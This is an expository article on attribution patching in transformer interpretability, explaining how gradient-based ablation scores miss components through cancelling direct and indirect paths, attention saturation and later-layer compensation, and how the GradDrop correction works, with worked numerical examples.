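# Cancelling paths and self-repair as limits of gradient-based ablation scores

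## Ablating a component and estimating the result from a gradient

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. Much of this work begins by asking which parts produce a particular behavior, such as a language model naming the right country for a city. The usual test is ablation, in which a researcher replaces one part's output with something uninformative, reruns the rest of the model and measures how much the answer changes. Large models have far too many parts to test one by one, so researchers often estimate the result from a gradient, the set of derivatives of the output with respect to each part's activity. One gradient computation gives a score for every part.

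These scores can be near zero even for a component that matters, because it may make the answer more likely along one path through the network and less likely along another. Later components may also compensate for an ablated one, so even a real ablation understates its effect.

### The residual stream

The models at issue are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position. Every layer reads these vectors and adds its own output to them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the update at position $t$ as

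$$z_t^{l} = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^{l} + m_t^{l}$$

where $a_t^l$ is the output of attention layer $l$, which moves information between positions, and $m_t^l$ is the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. The running sum $z$ is the residual stream. After the last layer the model rescales the sum to a standard size (a step called normalisation) and multiplies it by a fixed "unembedding" matrix. The result is one number per vocabulary token, its logit. A softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

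A component is any part of the model whose output we can replace at a given token position. This can be a whole layer, one attention head within an attention layer, or a single MLP neuron. The same neuron at two positions counts as two components, which is why the component counts below are so large.

### Activation patching

The crudest replacement value is zero, and another is an average over many prompts, but the most informative is usually the component's own activation on a second, matched prompt. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, completes with "Mary". This is the clean prompt, on which the behaviour occurs. The corrupted prompt has "Mary gave" instead of "John gave", so the right completion becomes "John". Both prompts are in English, contain the same two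 names and call for a name at the end. Most of the model should therefore run the same way on each, and moving an activation from one run to the other disturbs only what depends on which name is repeated.

Activation patching is ablation with a replacement value from the corrupted prompt. For a component $n$, a model $\mathcal{M}$ and a metric $\mathcal{L}$ that turns the model's output into a single number, its effect is

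$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(n \leftarrow n(x^{\text{corr}})))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}})\big)$$

The do-operator, from causal inference, means that the experimenter sets the component to the stated value regardless of its inputs, then recomputes everything downstream.

The metric here is the logit of the correct token. McGrath and colleagues use a similar metric, the logit of the model's top token minus the average logit over the vocabulary, and Nanda uses the difference between the "Mary" and "John" logits. An effect is always the metric after the replacement minus the metric before, so removing a helpful component gives a negative number. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, measure the negative log probability of the correct token, which goes up when the model gets worse, so their signs are reversed.

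The direction of patching also affects which components are found. Nanda's post mostly patches clean activations into the corrupted run, which finds components sufficient to restore the answer. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run, as in the formula above, finds components necessary for the answer. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, restoring one brings the answer back but removing one changes nothing, so the first method can find both components while the second finds neither.

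Activation patching takes a lot of compute because it requires one forward pass (one full run of the model) per component. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron components in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching every one would take 2.7 billion forward passes for each pair of prompts.

### The first-order estimate

Attribution patching (AtP) replaces all those runs with a linear approximation. Let $f(a)$ be the metric as a function of one component's activation, for a fixed prompt and with everything downstream free to respond. If the clean activation is $a$ and the replacement is $a + \delta$, activation patching measures $f(a+\delta) - f(a)$. Taylor's theorem expands this difference, and Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write it out with the error made explicit:

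$$f(a+\delta) - f(a) = \nabla f(a)\cdot\delta \; + \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta \; + \; \Phi(\delta)$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, and $\Phi$ collects whatever is of third order or higher. AtP keeps the first term and drops the rest:

$$\hat I_{\text{AtP}}(n) = \big(n(x^{\text{corr}}) - n(x^{\text{clean}})\big)^{\mathsf T}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}\bigg|_{\text{clean}}$$

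In words, the score is the change in activation multiplied by the slope of the metric at the clean activation.

AtP is fast because of backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients. It works backward from the output to the earliest layers, producing the derivative for every activation along the way, so one backward pass supplies the derivatives for all components. Two forward passes, one on each prompt, supply the activations, and the rest is multiplication and addition. Nanda works through an example with the attention heads in GPT-2 XL on a prompt of 100 tokens. The model has 1,200 heads, so patching each head at each position by brute force takes 120,000 forward passes, while AtP takes about as much compute as four, a 30,000-fold speed-up. He concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since nobody has to search by brute force.

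Nanda and Kramár et al. both use the score as a filter rather than a final answer. They rank all components by the absolute value of the score, then run real activation patching from the top of the list down. If a component's score is inflated, one forward pass is enough to rule it out. But a component whose score is too low may never be patched, in which case the error goes unnoticed. They therefore worry much more about false negatives than false positives.

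### Total, direct and indirect effects

A transformer component can influence the output directly, because its contribution stays in the residual stream until the unembedding, and indirectly, because later layers read that contribution and change what they add. These terms predate transformers. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which dates from 2001, gives the example of a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill may cause thrombosis directly, but it also lowers the risk indirectly by preventing pregnancies, which themselves promote thrombosis.

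Three nodes are enough for the definitions. Component $A$ has activation $a$. A later component $B$ has output $b = g(a)$. The metric $Y = h(a,b)$ depends on both. When $a'$ replaces $a$:

- The total effect lets $B$ respond: $TE = Y(\mathrm{do}(A=a')) - Y = h(a', g(a')) - h(a, g(a))$.
- The direct effect keeps $B$ at its clean value: $DE = Y(\mathrm{do}(A=a', B=g(a))) - Y = h(a', g(a)) - h(a, g(a))$.
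- The indirect effect keeps $A$ at its clean value and gives $B$ the output it would have had after the replacement: $IE = Y(\mathrm{do}(A=a, B=g(a'))) - Y = h(a, g(a')) - h(a, g(a))$.

The total effect is exactly what activation patching measures. The indirect effect is the odd one, because no variable exists that one could hold still to block the direct link from $A$ to $Y$. Pearl's solution was the nested construction above, which in medicine is hardly ever measurable: it requires knowing how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment. In a neural network it takes two runs and some bookkeeping. (McGrath and colleagues define the indirect effect a little differently. They set the later components to their values on the other prompt, which brings in changes that $A$ did not cause.)

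Only components at the last token position can directly affect the next-token prediction, because the model computes that prediction from the residual stream there. A component at an earlier position can act only through an attention head that carries its information forward. For components at the last position, McGrath and colleagues show that the direct effect on a logit is linear in the component's output when the scale factor of the final normalisation is held fixed.

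It is tempting to write $TE = DE + IE$, and for the gradient estimate that is exactly right. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dY}{da} = \frac{\partial h}{\partial a} + \frac{\partial h}{\partial b}\, g'(a)$$

Multiplied by $a' - a$, the first term is the estimate of the direct effect and the second is the estimate of the indirect effect, with no remaining term. *Estimation and Inference on Nonlinear and Heterogeneous Effects* (2017) gives the same decomposition for any differentiable outcome and mediator, where a mediator is a variable in $B$'s position. Kramár and colleagues extend the sum to a whole transformer. The direct path from a component to the output skips every later layer, each other path passes through one or more of them, and the AtP score is the sum of one term per path.

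Replacing an activation is a finite change, however, and finite changes interact. Subtracting the two partial effects from the total leaves

$$TE - DE - IE = h(a',b') - h(a',b) - h(a,b') + h(a,b)$$

with $b = g(a)$ and $b' = g(a')$. This remainder vanishes when $h$ is a function of $a$ plus a function of $b$, and in general not otherwise. Another of Pearl's examples shows how large it can get. A patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. Giving the drug while holding aspirin at its untreated level of zero achieves nothing, so the direct effect is zero. Suppose aspirin alone does nothing for the disease either. Then the indirect effect is also zero, and yet the treated patient recovers.

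A small numerical example shows that estimates can add up without being correct. Let $a = 2$, $a' = 0$ and $b = a^2/4$, so that $b$ falls from 1 to 0 when $A$ is replaced. We can compare a metric that only adds the two contributions with one that also includes their product.

| Metric | | Direct | Indirect | Direct + indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Y = a + b$ | measured | −2 | −1 | −3 | −3 |
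| | gradient estimate | −2 | −2 | −4 | −4 |
| $Y = a + b + ab/2$ | measured | −3 | −2 | −5 | −4 |
| | gradient estimate | −3 | −4 | −7 | −7 |

In both cases, the gradient estimates add up but give the wrong total, because the slope at $a = 2$ does not hold all the way down to 0. *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) expresses the total effect of a finite change as the integral of the local effect over the whole interval, whereas AtP multiplies the local effect at one end by the interval's width. The paper also points out that when the model has a product term, reversing the intervention no longer simply changes the signs of the direct and indirect effects. In the lower half of the table, removing $A$ has a direct effect of −3, but restoring it from 0 to 2 has a direct effect of only +2.

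For measured effects in a real transformer, $TE = DE + IE$ is only an approximation. The layers add their outputs to the residual stream, so a logit would split exactly into a direct and an indirect part if the final normalisation did not divide by the size of the whole sum, which every component alters. A metric based on log probability also involves the softmax. Splitting the indirect part among individual later layers is even less accurate, because those layers respond nonlinearly to one another's outputs. Kramár and colleagues assume the equation in a rough explanation of one way in which AtP fails.

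### Two questions to keep apart

Anyone with enough computing time can check how well the gradient score approximates the measured ablation in a given model by running the patches. The results so far are mixed. Nanda found good agreement in GPT-2 Small for the outputs of attention heads and poor agreement for the first MLP layer and for patches of the entire residual stream. He suspected that the model's normalisation steps (LayerNorm) caused much of the error in residual-stream patches. But *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that attribution patching on the residual stream was no more accurate in a version of GPT-2 Small fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, which suggests that other nonlinearities are responsible. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the network downstream of the patch responds. In three model families, the curvature of the full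 network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

The errors can also be concentrated in a few components. In the GPT-2 experiments of *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Good agreement in one architecture doesn't guarantee good agreement in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports no significant correlation between attribution and activation patching in π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions (r = 0.089, p = 0.49).

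A measured ablation may not reflect what the component does in the intact model, because later layers may behave differently when the component is missing. More computing time would not resolve this doubt, which is about the measurement itself. McGrath and colleagues warn that total effect, when used to rank components, does not fully reflect the structure of the intact network. Kramár and colleagues, who judge AtP by its agreement with activation patching, acknowledge that compensation by later components could hide further false negatives that their evaluation would not count.

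A score can do badly on one question and well on the other. Nanda argues that this may happen with attention heads that other heads substitute for after an ablation. Such a head hardly matters according to patching, but the linear estimate is likely to flag it as important. He considers that error partly an advantage.

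## Direct and indirect effects that cancel

When a component's effects along different paths actually offset each other, an AtP score near zero is correct. But the score is a sum of estimates, and when large estimates offset each other, an error that is small relative to one of them can be as large as their sum.

### The gradient as a sum over paths

A path from a component to the model's output goes through some of the later layers and bypasses the others, so the set of layers it goes through identifies it. Kramár and colleagues accordingly split the gradient into one term per path:

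$$\nabla_n \mathcal{L} = \sum_{P \subseteq \{1,\dots,m\}} g_P$$

Here $m$ is the number of layers after the component's layer, and $g_P$ is the gradient along the path that goes through exactly the layers in the set $P$. The direct path is the one where $P$ is empty. The score of a path is $g_P$ times the change in activation.

The formula follows from the fact that layers add to the stream. A small change arriving at layer $\ell$ leaves it as the same change plus the layer's response, so the layer multiplies the change by $I + J_\ell$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J_\ell$ is the matrix of the layer's derivatives. With $m$ later layers the change is multiplied by

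$$(I + J_m)\cdots(I + J_2)(I + J_1)$$

Expanding the product gives $2^m$ paths, one for each way of choosing $I$ (bypass) or $J_\ell$ (go through) at each of the $m$ later layers. A neuron in the first of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers has 11 layers after it, so it has 2,048 paths. Kramár and colleagues argue that a typical component's effect hardly depends on most of the later layers, so most of these paths probably contribute little.

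Two later layers are enough to produce cancellation. Suppose the stream is a single number, the metric is its final value, and replacing the component lowers the stream by 1.00. The first later layer has a slope of −0.80, so it adds back 0.80 for every unit lost. The second has a slope of −0.95.

| Path | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Through the first later layer only | −1.00 × −0.80 | +0.80 |
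| Through the second later layer only | −1.00 × −0.95 | +0.95 |
| Through both | −1.00 × −0.80 × −0.95 | −0.76 |
| Sum | | −0.01 |

The path through both layers has the same sign as the direct path, because the second layer also counteracts what the first one added. The three indirect paths sum to +0.99. Every path score in the table is at least 0.76 in absolute value, yet the component's AtP score is −0.01.

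### How cancellation magnifies a small error

The table uses slopes at the clean activation. A real ablation changes the stream by a full unit, and the later layers may respond less to a change that large than their slopes predict. Suppose they add back 0.90 in total instead of 0.99. The measured total effect is then −1.00 + 0.90 = −0.10, while the score is still −0.01. The score is too small by a factor of ten, although the estimate of the indirect effect is only 10% too high.

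Kramár and colleagues describe cancellation between direct and indirect effects as one of two common causes of false negatives in AtP. They attribute the error to nonlinearities along the indirect path, such as softmax and GELU (a smooth activation function for MLP neurons), and note that the score can be orders of magnitude smaller than the true effect.

A general rule follows in two lines. Let $D$ be the direct effect and $T$ the measured total, and let $I$ now stand for the rest of the total, $I = T - D$. (With this definition the two parts add up exactly, because $I$ absorbs the interaction between them.) If the gradient gets the direct effect right and estimates the indirect effect as $(1+\varepsilon)I$, then

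$$\text{score} = D + (1+\varepsilon)I = T + \varepsilon I$$

$$\frac{|\text{score} - T|}{|T|} = |\varepsilon|\,\frac{|I|}{|T|}$$

The relative error of the total is the error fraction times |indirect| / |total|. In the example, this is 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.10, or 90%. If the indirect effect had been −0.90, with the same sign as the direct effect, the total would have been −1.90 and the same 10% error would have changed the score by less than 5%.

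The amplification can be worse when there are several indirect paths of mixed sign. The numerator is then at most the sum of the paths' absolute contributions. In the table above, this sum is 2.51, although the signed contributions add up to only 0.99.

Putting all the error in the indirect part is a reasonable simplification, because a direct effect on a logit is linear in the component's output apart from the final normalisation, whereas every indirect path goes through at least one more nonlinear layer. Zhang and Wang's measurements in GPT-2 are consistent with this. Their median estimate of how quickly the metric's curvature changes along a patch fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, where few layers remain downstream. They found no such steady decline in Gemma-2-2B.

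The score reaches zero when the error fraction equals |total| / |indirect|, which here is 0.10 / 0.90, or 11.1%, and a larger error flips its sign. A 12% error raises the indirect estimate to +1.008 and the score to +0.008, which suggests that removing the component slightly helps.

| Error in the indirect estimate | Estimated indirect effect | Score | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | +0.810 | −0.190 | −0.10 |
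| 0% | +0.900 | −0.100 | −0.10 |
| +5% | +0.945 | −0.055 | −0.10 |
| +10% | +0.990 | −0.010 | −0.10 |
| +12% | +1.008 | +0.008 | −0.10 |
| +20% | +1.080 | +0.080 | −0.10 |

The score hides a component only when the gradient's error nearly equals the effect left after cancellation. For the score to be less than a tenth the size of the true effect, the gradient must overestimate the indirect effect by between 10% and 12.2%. At 20%, the score has the wrong sign but is large again, so a researcher who ranks components by absolute value would still find this one. If the gradient underestimates the indirect effect, the score is too large.

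Overestimates seem common. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares estimated with measured effects for edges, the connections between pairs of components. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, so the estimates were about twice as large as the measured effects. As the activation for the most extreme edge moved toward its corrupted value, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off. Later layers that level off in the same way would add back less than their slopes predict, which is the error in the example. However, the comparison does not separate direct from indirect paths.

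### A small total, a missed total and a wrong sign

A score near zero can be correct. If the direct effect is −1.00 and the later layers add back 1.00, ablation changes nothing, and a score of zero is accurate. A near-zero score is a false negative only when the measured total effect is sizeable. The section on redundant components discusses whether a component whose effects cancel still matters to the model.

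| | Direct effect | Indirect, measured | Indirect, estimated | Total, measured | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total really is zero | −1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total missed | −1.00 | +0.90 | +0.99 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Wrong sign | −1.00 | +0.90 | +1.08 | −0.10 | +0.08 |

Whether an effect of −0.10 is large depends on the effects of the other components. If most neurons have effects of a few thousandths, it would rank near the top, but with a score of −0.01 it could rank much lower.

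A wrong sign matters least to someone who uses AtP as a filter, because they can find the true sign by patching the component, which takes one forward pass. It matters more to someone who uses the scores directly, for example to sort components into those that promote an answer and those that suppress it.

The score alone isn't enough to distinguish the first row from the second. Zhang and Wang propose a check that needs no patching: compute the leading error term of the linear approximation, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta$, and divide its size by the size of the score. A ratio well below 1 means the score is probably sound, and a ratio near 1 means curvature could change the score's size or sign. But cancellation shrinks the denominator, so the ratio can be very large for a component with hardly any true effect. They therefore recommend looking at the absolute size of the error term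 when the score is near zero.

Zhang and Wang ranked GPT-2's 144 attention heads by measured effect and by score on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Head 11 in layer 4 came 7th by measured effect but 27th by score. The score understated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The ratio for this head was 1.32, so the check would have flagged it. They didn't break the effect down by path, so we don't know whether cancellation caused the understatement.

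### The contraceptive pill and faithfulness

Cancelling paths were a problem in the study of causation long before anyone applied gradients to language models. Pearl's example of a pill that promotes thrombosis directly but also prevents it by preventing pregnancy goes back to a 1976 paper by the philosopher Germund Hesslow. Suppose that among 10,000 women the pill causes four extra cases through its effect on the blood and prevents four by preventing pregnancies. Women who take it then get thrombosis exactly as often as women who don't, so comparing the two groups shows no effect. Comparing only the women in each group who are not pregnant would reveal the four extra cases. Holding later components at their clean values to measure a direct effect follows the same approach.

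The example was a problem for philosophers who define a cause as something that changes the probability of its effect, because here the probability stays the same. *Path-Specific Effects* (2019) argues for considering each path separately. Roughly, the effect along one path is how much a change in the cause would change the outcome if the influence travelled only along that path. The path scores above are the gradient version of this idea.

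Algorithms that infer causal structure from observed data generally treat independence between two variables as the absence of a causal connection. This relies on an assumption called faithfulness. When a connection exists but its effects cancel, the data lack faithfulness to the structure that generated them, as the blog post *Causal faithfulness and the hot hand "fallacy"* puts it. The usual defence of the assumption is that exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence.

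That defence is weaker for gradient scores. A violation of faithfulness requires the true total to be zero, as in the first row of the table, whereas AtP can produce a false negative whenever the total is small enough for an ordinary estimation error to swamp it. Cancellation in a trained network also need not be a coincidence, because later layers sometimes systematically counteract what earlier ones wrote (the erasure discussed two sections below). However, an experimenter can intervene on any path in a network, which epidemiologists can't do with the pill.

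### Cancellation across prompts

A component can also have effects of opposite sign on different prompts. If ablating a head lowers the metric by 0.50 on one prompt pair and raises it by 0.40 on another, the average effect is only −0.05. Kramár and colleagues worried that such averages, combined with imprecise estimates, would hide important components. When they score components over a set of prompt pairs, they therefore take the absolute value for each pair before averaging:

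$$\hat c_{\text{AtP}}(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\big|\hat I_{\text{AtP}}(n;\, x^{\text{clean}}, x^{\text{corr}})\big|\,\right]$$

For the head in the example, this gives 0.45. To measure how often signs differ, they define a cancellation ratio for each component:

$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum I(n)\right|}{\sum \left|I(n)\right|}$$

Both sums run over the prompt pairs. The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. In the example it is 1 − 0.10/0.90, or 0.89. They computed it for several sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, on 120 prompt pairs similar to the John and Mary sentence, and report that effects often cancel across prompts. They did not measure how many false negatives would result from taking the absolute value after averaging.

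Taking absolute values for each prompt pair does not prevent cancellation across paths. Backpropagation already sums the paths when it computes the gradient for a single pair, so a score of −0.01 left by cancellation only becomes 0.01.

Using many prompts helps with cancelling paths. Kramár and colleagues found that this failure tends to depend on the particular prompt pair, so correcting for it brings less benefit over a whole distribution. This is unsurprising given the narrow window in the error table. A neuron whose direct and indirect estimates cancel almost perfectly for Barcelona may have estimates that cancel much less closely for another city, and one large score is enough to raise its average.

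However, using more prompts does not generally correct AtP's errors. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* reports that a component's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt within a task, and that the errors left after averaging mostly share one sign. A constant error can still hide a neuron on one prompt and not on the next, because the neuron's total effect can change. For example, an error of +0.09 hides a neuron when its total effect is −0.10, but not when it is −0.40.

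### Flat gradients

The other common cause of false negatives that Kramár and colleagues identify is saturation, which can occur with only one path. An attention head uses a softmax to divide its attention among tokens, based on how well a query vector at one position matches key vectors at others. If the head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, slightly changing that token's key makes almost no difference, so the gradient is close to zero. Replacing the key with the one from the corrupted prompt may still shift attention to other tokens.

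When only one key varies, its attention weight is a sigmoid function of the match. Suppose the sigmoid's input is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 after the replacement. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. The slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the change is −8 × 0.0025, or −0.02. The estimate is too small by a factor of more than 40, even though there is no effect of the opposite sign.

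Individual path scores distinguish saturation from cancellation. Under saturation, all the paths through the flat function have small scores, whereas under cancellation, large path scores add up to a small one. Blocking some of the paths can reveal a cancellation, but it doesn't help with saturation because the function is still flat. For saturated attention, Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax exactly with the replaced query or key and use the gradient only for the computation after the softmax.

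When the researchers applied both corrections to the attention components of Pythia-12B, on a prompt about a city and its country, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax, so saturation was apparently the bigger problem for attention in that test. For MLP neurons, whose activations they take after the nonlinearity, they tried to demonstrate failures caused by cancellation.

### Three neurons in Pythia-12B

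The clean prompt gives the city as Barcelona and leaves the country for the model to fill in, so the correct next token is "Spain". The corrupted prompt replaces Barcelona with Beijing. Kramár and colleagues compared each neuron's true rank, measured by activation patching, with its AtP rank. They repeated the comparison with GradDrop, a correction that blocks the gradient through one layer at a time. The neurons that were AtP's largest false negatives ranked much higher with the correction.

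To test whether cancellation had affected these neurons, they computed a direct-effect ratio, the absolute direct effect divided by the absolute total effect.

A ratio above 1 means that the direct effect is larger than the total effect, which is possible only if the indirect effect has the opposite sign. In the worked example, the ratio is 1.00 / 0.10, or 10. A ratio below 1 rules out severe cancellation between direct and indirect effects, but not mild cancellation. For instance, a direct effect of +0.40 and an indirect effect of −1.40 have opposite signs but give a ratio of 0.4.

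The three worst false negatives that GradDrop corrected had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. Among all neurons with a direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77.

The error rule can be used to estimate how large an error would hide each of the first two neurons. For the neuron with a ratio of 12.2, if the direct and total effects have the same sign, the indirect effect is 11.2 times the total, so overestimating it by 9% brings the score to zero. If the signs differ, the indirect effect is 13.2 times the total, and underestimating it by 8% brings the score to zero. For the neuron with a ratio of 5.35, the corresponding errors are 23% and 16%.

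Errors of this size are plausible. Zhang and Wang found a median AtP error of 4.3% in Pythia-410M and 6.2% in Pythia-2.8B for neurons taken after the nonlinearity, as here. These are errors in the total effect, in smaller models and with a random token as the corruption, so they are only a rough guide. But an indirect estimate off by 8 or 9% would not be unusual, and with an indirect effect that large, the error could make the neuron drop out of the ranking.

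The third neuron's ratio of 0 means that it has no direct effect, which is true by definition of any MLP neuron before the last token position. Any cancellation must therefore be between indirect paths, for example through two attention layers that carry the neuron's information forward with opposite effects on "Spain". The ratio cannot detect this. The correction is some evidence for it, since blocking a layer can raise a score substantially only if the paths through that layer were offsetting the others. But this is evidence about the estimated path scores, and Kramár and colleagues did not report measured effects for the separate indirect paths.

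This evidence doesn't show how common the problem is. The three neurons come from one model and one prompt pair, and Kramár and colleagues picked them because they were bad misses that GradDrop had fixed. Half of the neurons with a direct effect have a ratio below the median of 0.77, but the median doesn't show how many have a ratio above 5. If many neurons with ratios that high were ranked correctly, a high ratio would be at most part of the reason for a miss. To estimate prevalence, we would need the ratios of all the neurons that AtP missed and of neurons with similar total effects that it found.

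## GradDrop and other corrections for cancellation

Leaving out some of the paths before adding up the rest can expose a cancellation. GradDrop does this one layer at a time. Kramár and colleagues introduced it alongside the exact softmax recomputation for attention, and they use the name AtP\* for AtP with both corrections.

### One backward pass per layer

GradDrop starts from the two forward passes that AtP needs anyway. It then runs backpropagation once for each of the model's $L$ layers. In the run for layer $\ell$, it sets the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero, so the gradient can get past layer $\ell$ only along the stream itself. Multiplying this altered gradient by the change in activation gives every component a new score, $\hat I_\ell(n)$. GradDrop then adds up the absolute values of the $L$ scores and divides by $L-1$:

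$$\hat c_{\text{GD}}(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat I_\ell(n)\big|$$

With several prompt pairs, it averages the result over the pairs.

Zeroing the gradient through a layer is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its clean value. So $\hat I_\ell(n)$ estimates what would happen if we ablated the component while layer $\ell$ went on producing what it produced on the clean prompt. In terms of paths, if $s_P$ is the score of the path through the layers in $P$, the run for layer $\ell$ omits every path that goes through $\ell$:

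$$\hat I_\ell(n) = \sum_{P \,:\, \ell \notin P} s_P$$

The divisor is $L-1$ because one of the runs always returns zero. A component's output enters the stream as part of its own layer's contribution, so dropping that layer removes even the direct path, which remains in the other $L-1$ runs. If no later layer responds to the component, each of those runs returns the ordinary AtP score, and dividing their total by $L-1$ gives that same score.

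GradDrop adds $L$ backward passes per prompt pair, all of which reuse the activations from one forward pass. Kramár and colleagues note that reusing intermediate results reduces this to $(L+1)/2$. Dropping layer $\ell$ doesn't affect the gradients above it, so the backward pass for that layer can start at $\ell$ instead of the output, and on average covers about half the model. For Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers, this means 18.5 passes instead of 36. This is far less computation than patching every neuron, but much more than AtP's single backward pass.

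### A ranking aid, not an effect size

In the running example, a component has a direct effect of −1.00 and an estimated indirect effect of +0.99, for an AtP score of −0.01. The measured indirect effect is only +0.90, so the true total is −0.10. Suppose the whole indirect effect goes through one later layer of a 12-layer model. The 12 runs then give:

- 0 when GradDrop drops the component's own layer
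- 1.00 when it drops the later layer that responds, because only the direct effect remains
- 0.01 when it drops any of the other ten layers

These add up to 1.10, and dividing by 11 gives 0.10. The score has risen tenfold, so the component will move far up the ranking.

The match with the true total of −0.10 is a coincidence. For one responding layer, the GradDrop score is

$$\frac{|\text{direct}| + (L-2)\,|\text{AtP score}|}{L-1}$$

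and the true total doesn't appear in it. In a 32-layer model, the same component scores (1.00 + 30 × 0.01) / 31, or about 0.042. The informative run is one of 31 instead of one of 11, so the average dilutes it more.

| Direct | Estimated indirect | Measured total | AtP, absolute | GradDrop, 12 layers | GradDrop, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | +0.99 | −0.10 | 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.042 |
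| −1.00 | +1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.091 | 0.032 |
| −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 | 2.00 | 1.909 | 1.968 |

The components in the first and third rows have the same true effect, but in the 32-layer model one's score is less than half the other's. GradDrop also discards the sign, so it can't distinguish components that promote an answer from those that suppress it.

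In the second row, the indirect effect is exactly +1.00, and the gradient estimates it correctly. Ablating this component changes nothing. AtP correctly scores it zero, but GradDrop scores it 0.091 in a 12-layer model. That score is a false positive as an estimate of activation patching, and one forward pass is enough to detect it.

GradDrop may rank a component highly even though its total effect is small. Whether this is a mistake in a wider sense depends on what the researcher wants to find. Activation patching undervalues components that later layers compensate for, and Kramár and colleagues suggest that GradDrop may partly correct this because one of its runs leaves out that compensation. However, if we then patch the top-ranked components and keep only those with a large total effect, we discard the compensated components again. To keep them, we would need to measure something else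 as well, such as their direct effect.

### Three requirements and their bounds

Kramár and colleagues set three requirements for GradDrop and give a bound for each. The algebra behind the bounds is sound, apart from one simplification, but each bound relies on an assumption about trained networks that Kramár and colleagues describe only as likely. Below, $\hat I$ is the AtP score, $\hat D$ is its direct part, and $K$ is the set of later layers that matter for the component.

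**Scores should not become much smaller than AtP's**, since that would create new false negatives. Dropping a layer that doesn't matter leaves the score as it was. Leaving aside the component's own layer, this happens in $L-|K|-1$ of the runs, and the remaining runs can't contribute less than zero:

$$\hat c_{\text{GD}} \;\ge\; \frac{L-|K|-1}{L-1}\,|\hat I|$$

If only one of 12 layers matters, a score can fall by at most an eleventh. The fourth row of the table shows such a fall, from 2.00 to 1.91. But if a neuron in the first layer affects all 11 later layers, the lower bound is zero and guarantees nothing. Kramár and colleagues assume that $K$ is usually small, citing earlier work on residual networks as support.

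**Scores should not usually become much larger than AtP's**, because false positives take up forward passes that could go to real effects. No run can return more than the sum of all the absolute path scores, so

$$\hat c_{\text{GD}} \;\le\; \frac{L-|K|-1}{L-1}\,|\hat I| + \frac{|K|}{L-1}\sum_P |s_P|$$

GradDrop can therefore multiply a score by $\alpha$ only if the absolute path scores add up to at least $1 + (\alpha-1)(L-1)/|K|$ times the net score. The paper gives $\alpha(L-1)/|K|$, which neglects the first term of the bound and so requires somewhat more cancellation than necessary. With 12 layers, only one of which matters, tripling a score requires a ratio of at least 23. Kramár and colleagues consider that much cancellation possible but generally unlikely when $\alpha$ is above three. In the running example, the ratio is 1.99 / 0.01, or 199.

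**Scores should become much larger when cancellation has hidden a component.** In that case the AtP score is tiny compared with the direct effect, so the estimated indirect effect must be nearly as large as the direct effect. Every indirect path goes through at least one later layer, so at least one run omits it. The question is how far these omissions move the score in total, relative to the indirect effect:

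$$\beta = \frac{\sum_{\ell \in K} |\hat I - \hat I_\ell|}{|\hat I - \hat D|}$$

Given $\beta$, the algebra yields

$$\hat c_{\text{GD}} \;\ge\; \frac{\beta}{L-1}\,|\hat D| + \frac{L-2|K|-1-\beta}{L-1}\,|\hat I|$$

This exceeds the AtP score whenever $\beta|\hat D| > (2|K|+\beta)|\hat I|$. If each indirect path goes through exactly one later layer, $\beta$ is at least 1 by the triangle inequality. This is not guaranteed for longer paths, and Kramár and colleagues say only that a much smaller $\beta$ is intuitively unlikely.

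It is easy to construct one, however. In the earlier example with two later layers, the path scores were −1.00, +0.80, +0.95 and, for the path through both layers, −0.76. Dropping the first of these layers leaves −1.00 + 0.95 = −0.05, and dropping the second leaves −1.00 + 0.80 = −0.20. Together the two runs move the score by only 0.23, so $\beta$ is 0.23. In a 12-layer model, the GradDrop score is (0.05 + 0.20 + 9 × 0.01) / 11, or 0.031. This is still three times the AtP score, but less than a third of the GradDrop score when a single layer counteracts the direct effect, because when we drop one of the two layers, the other still cancels most of that effect.

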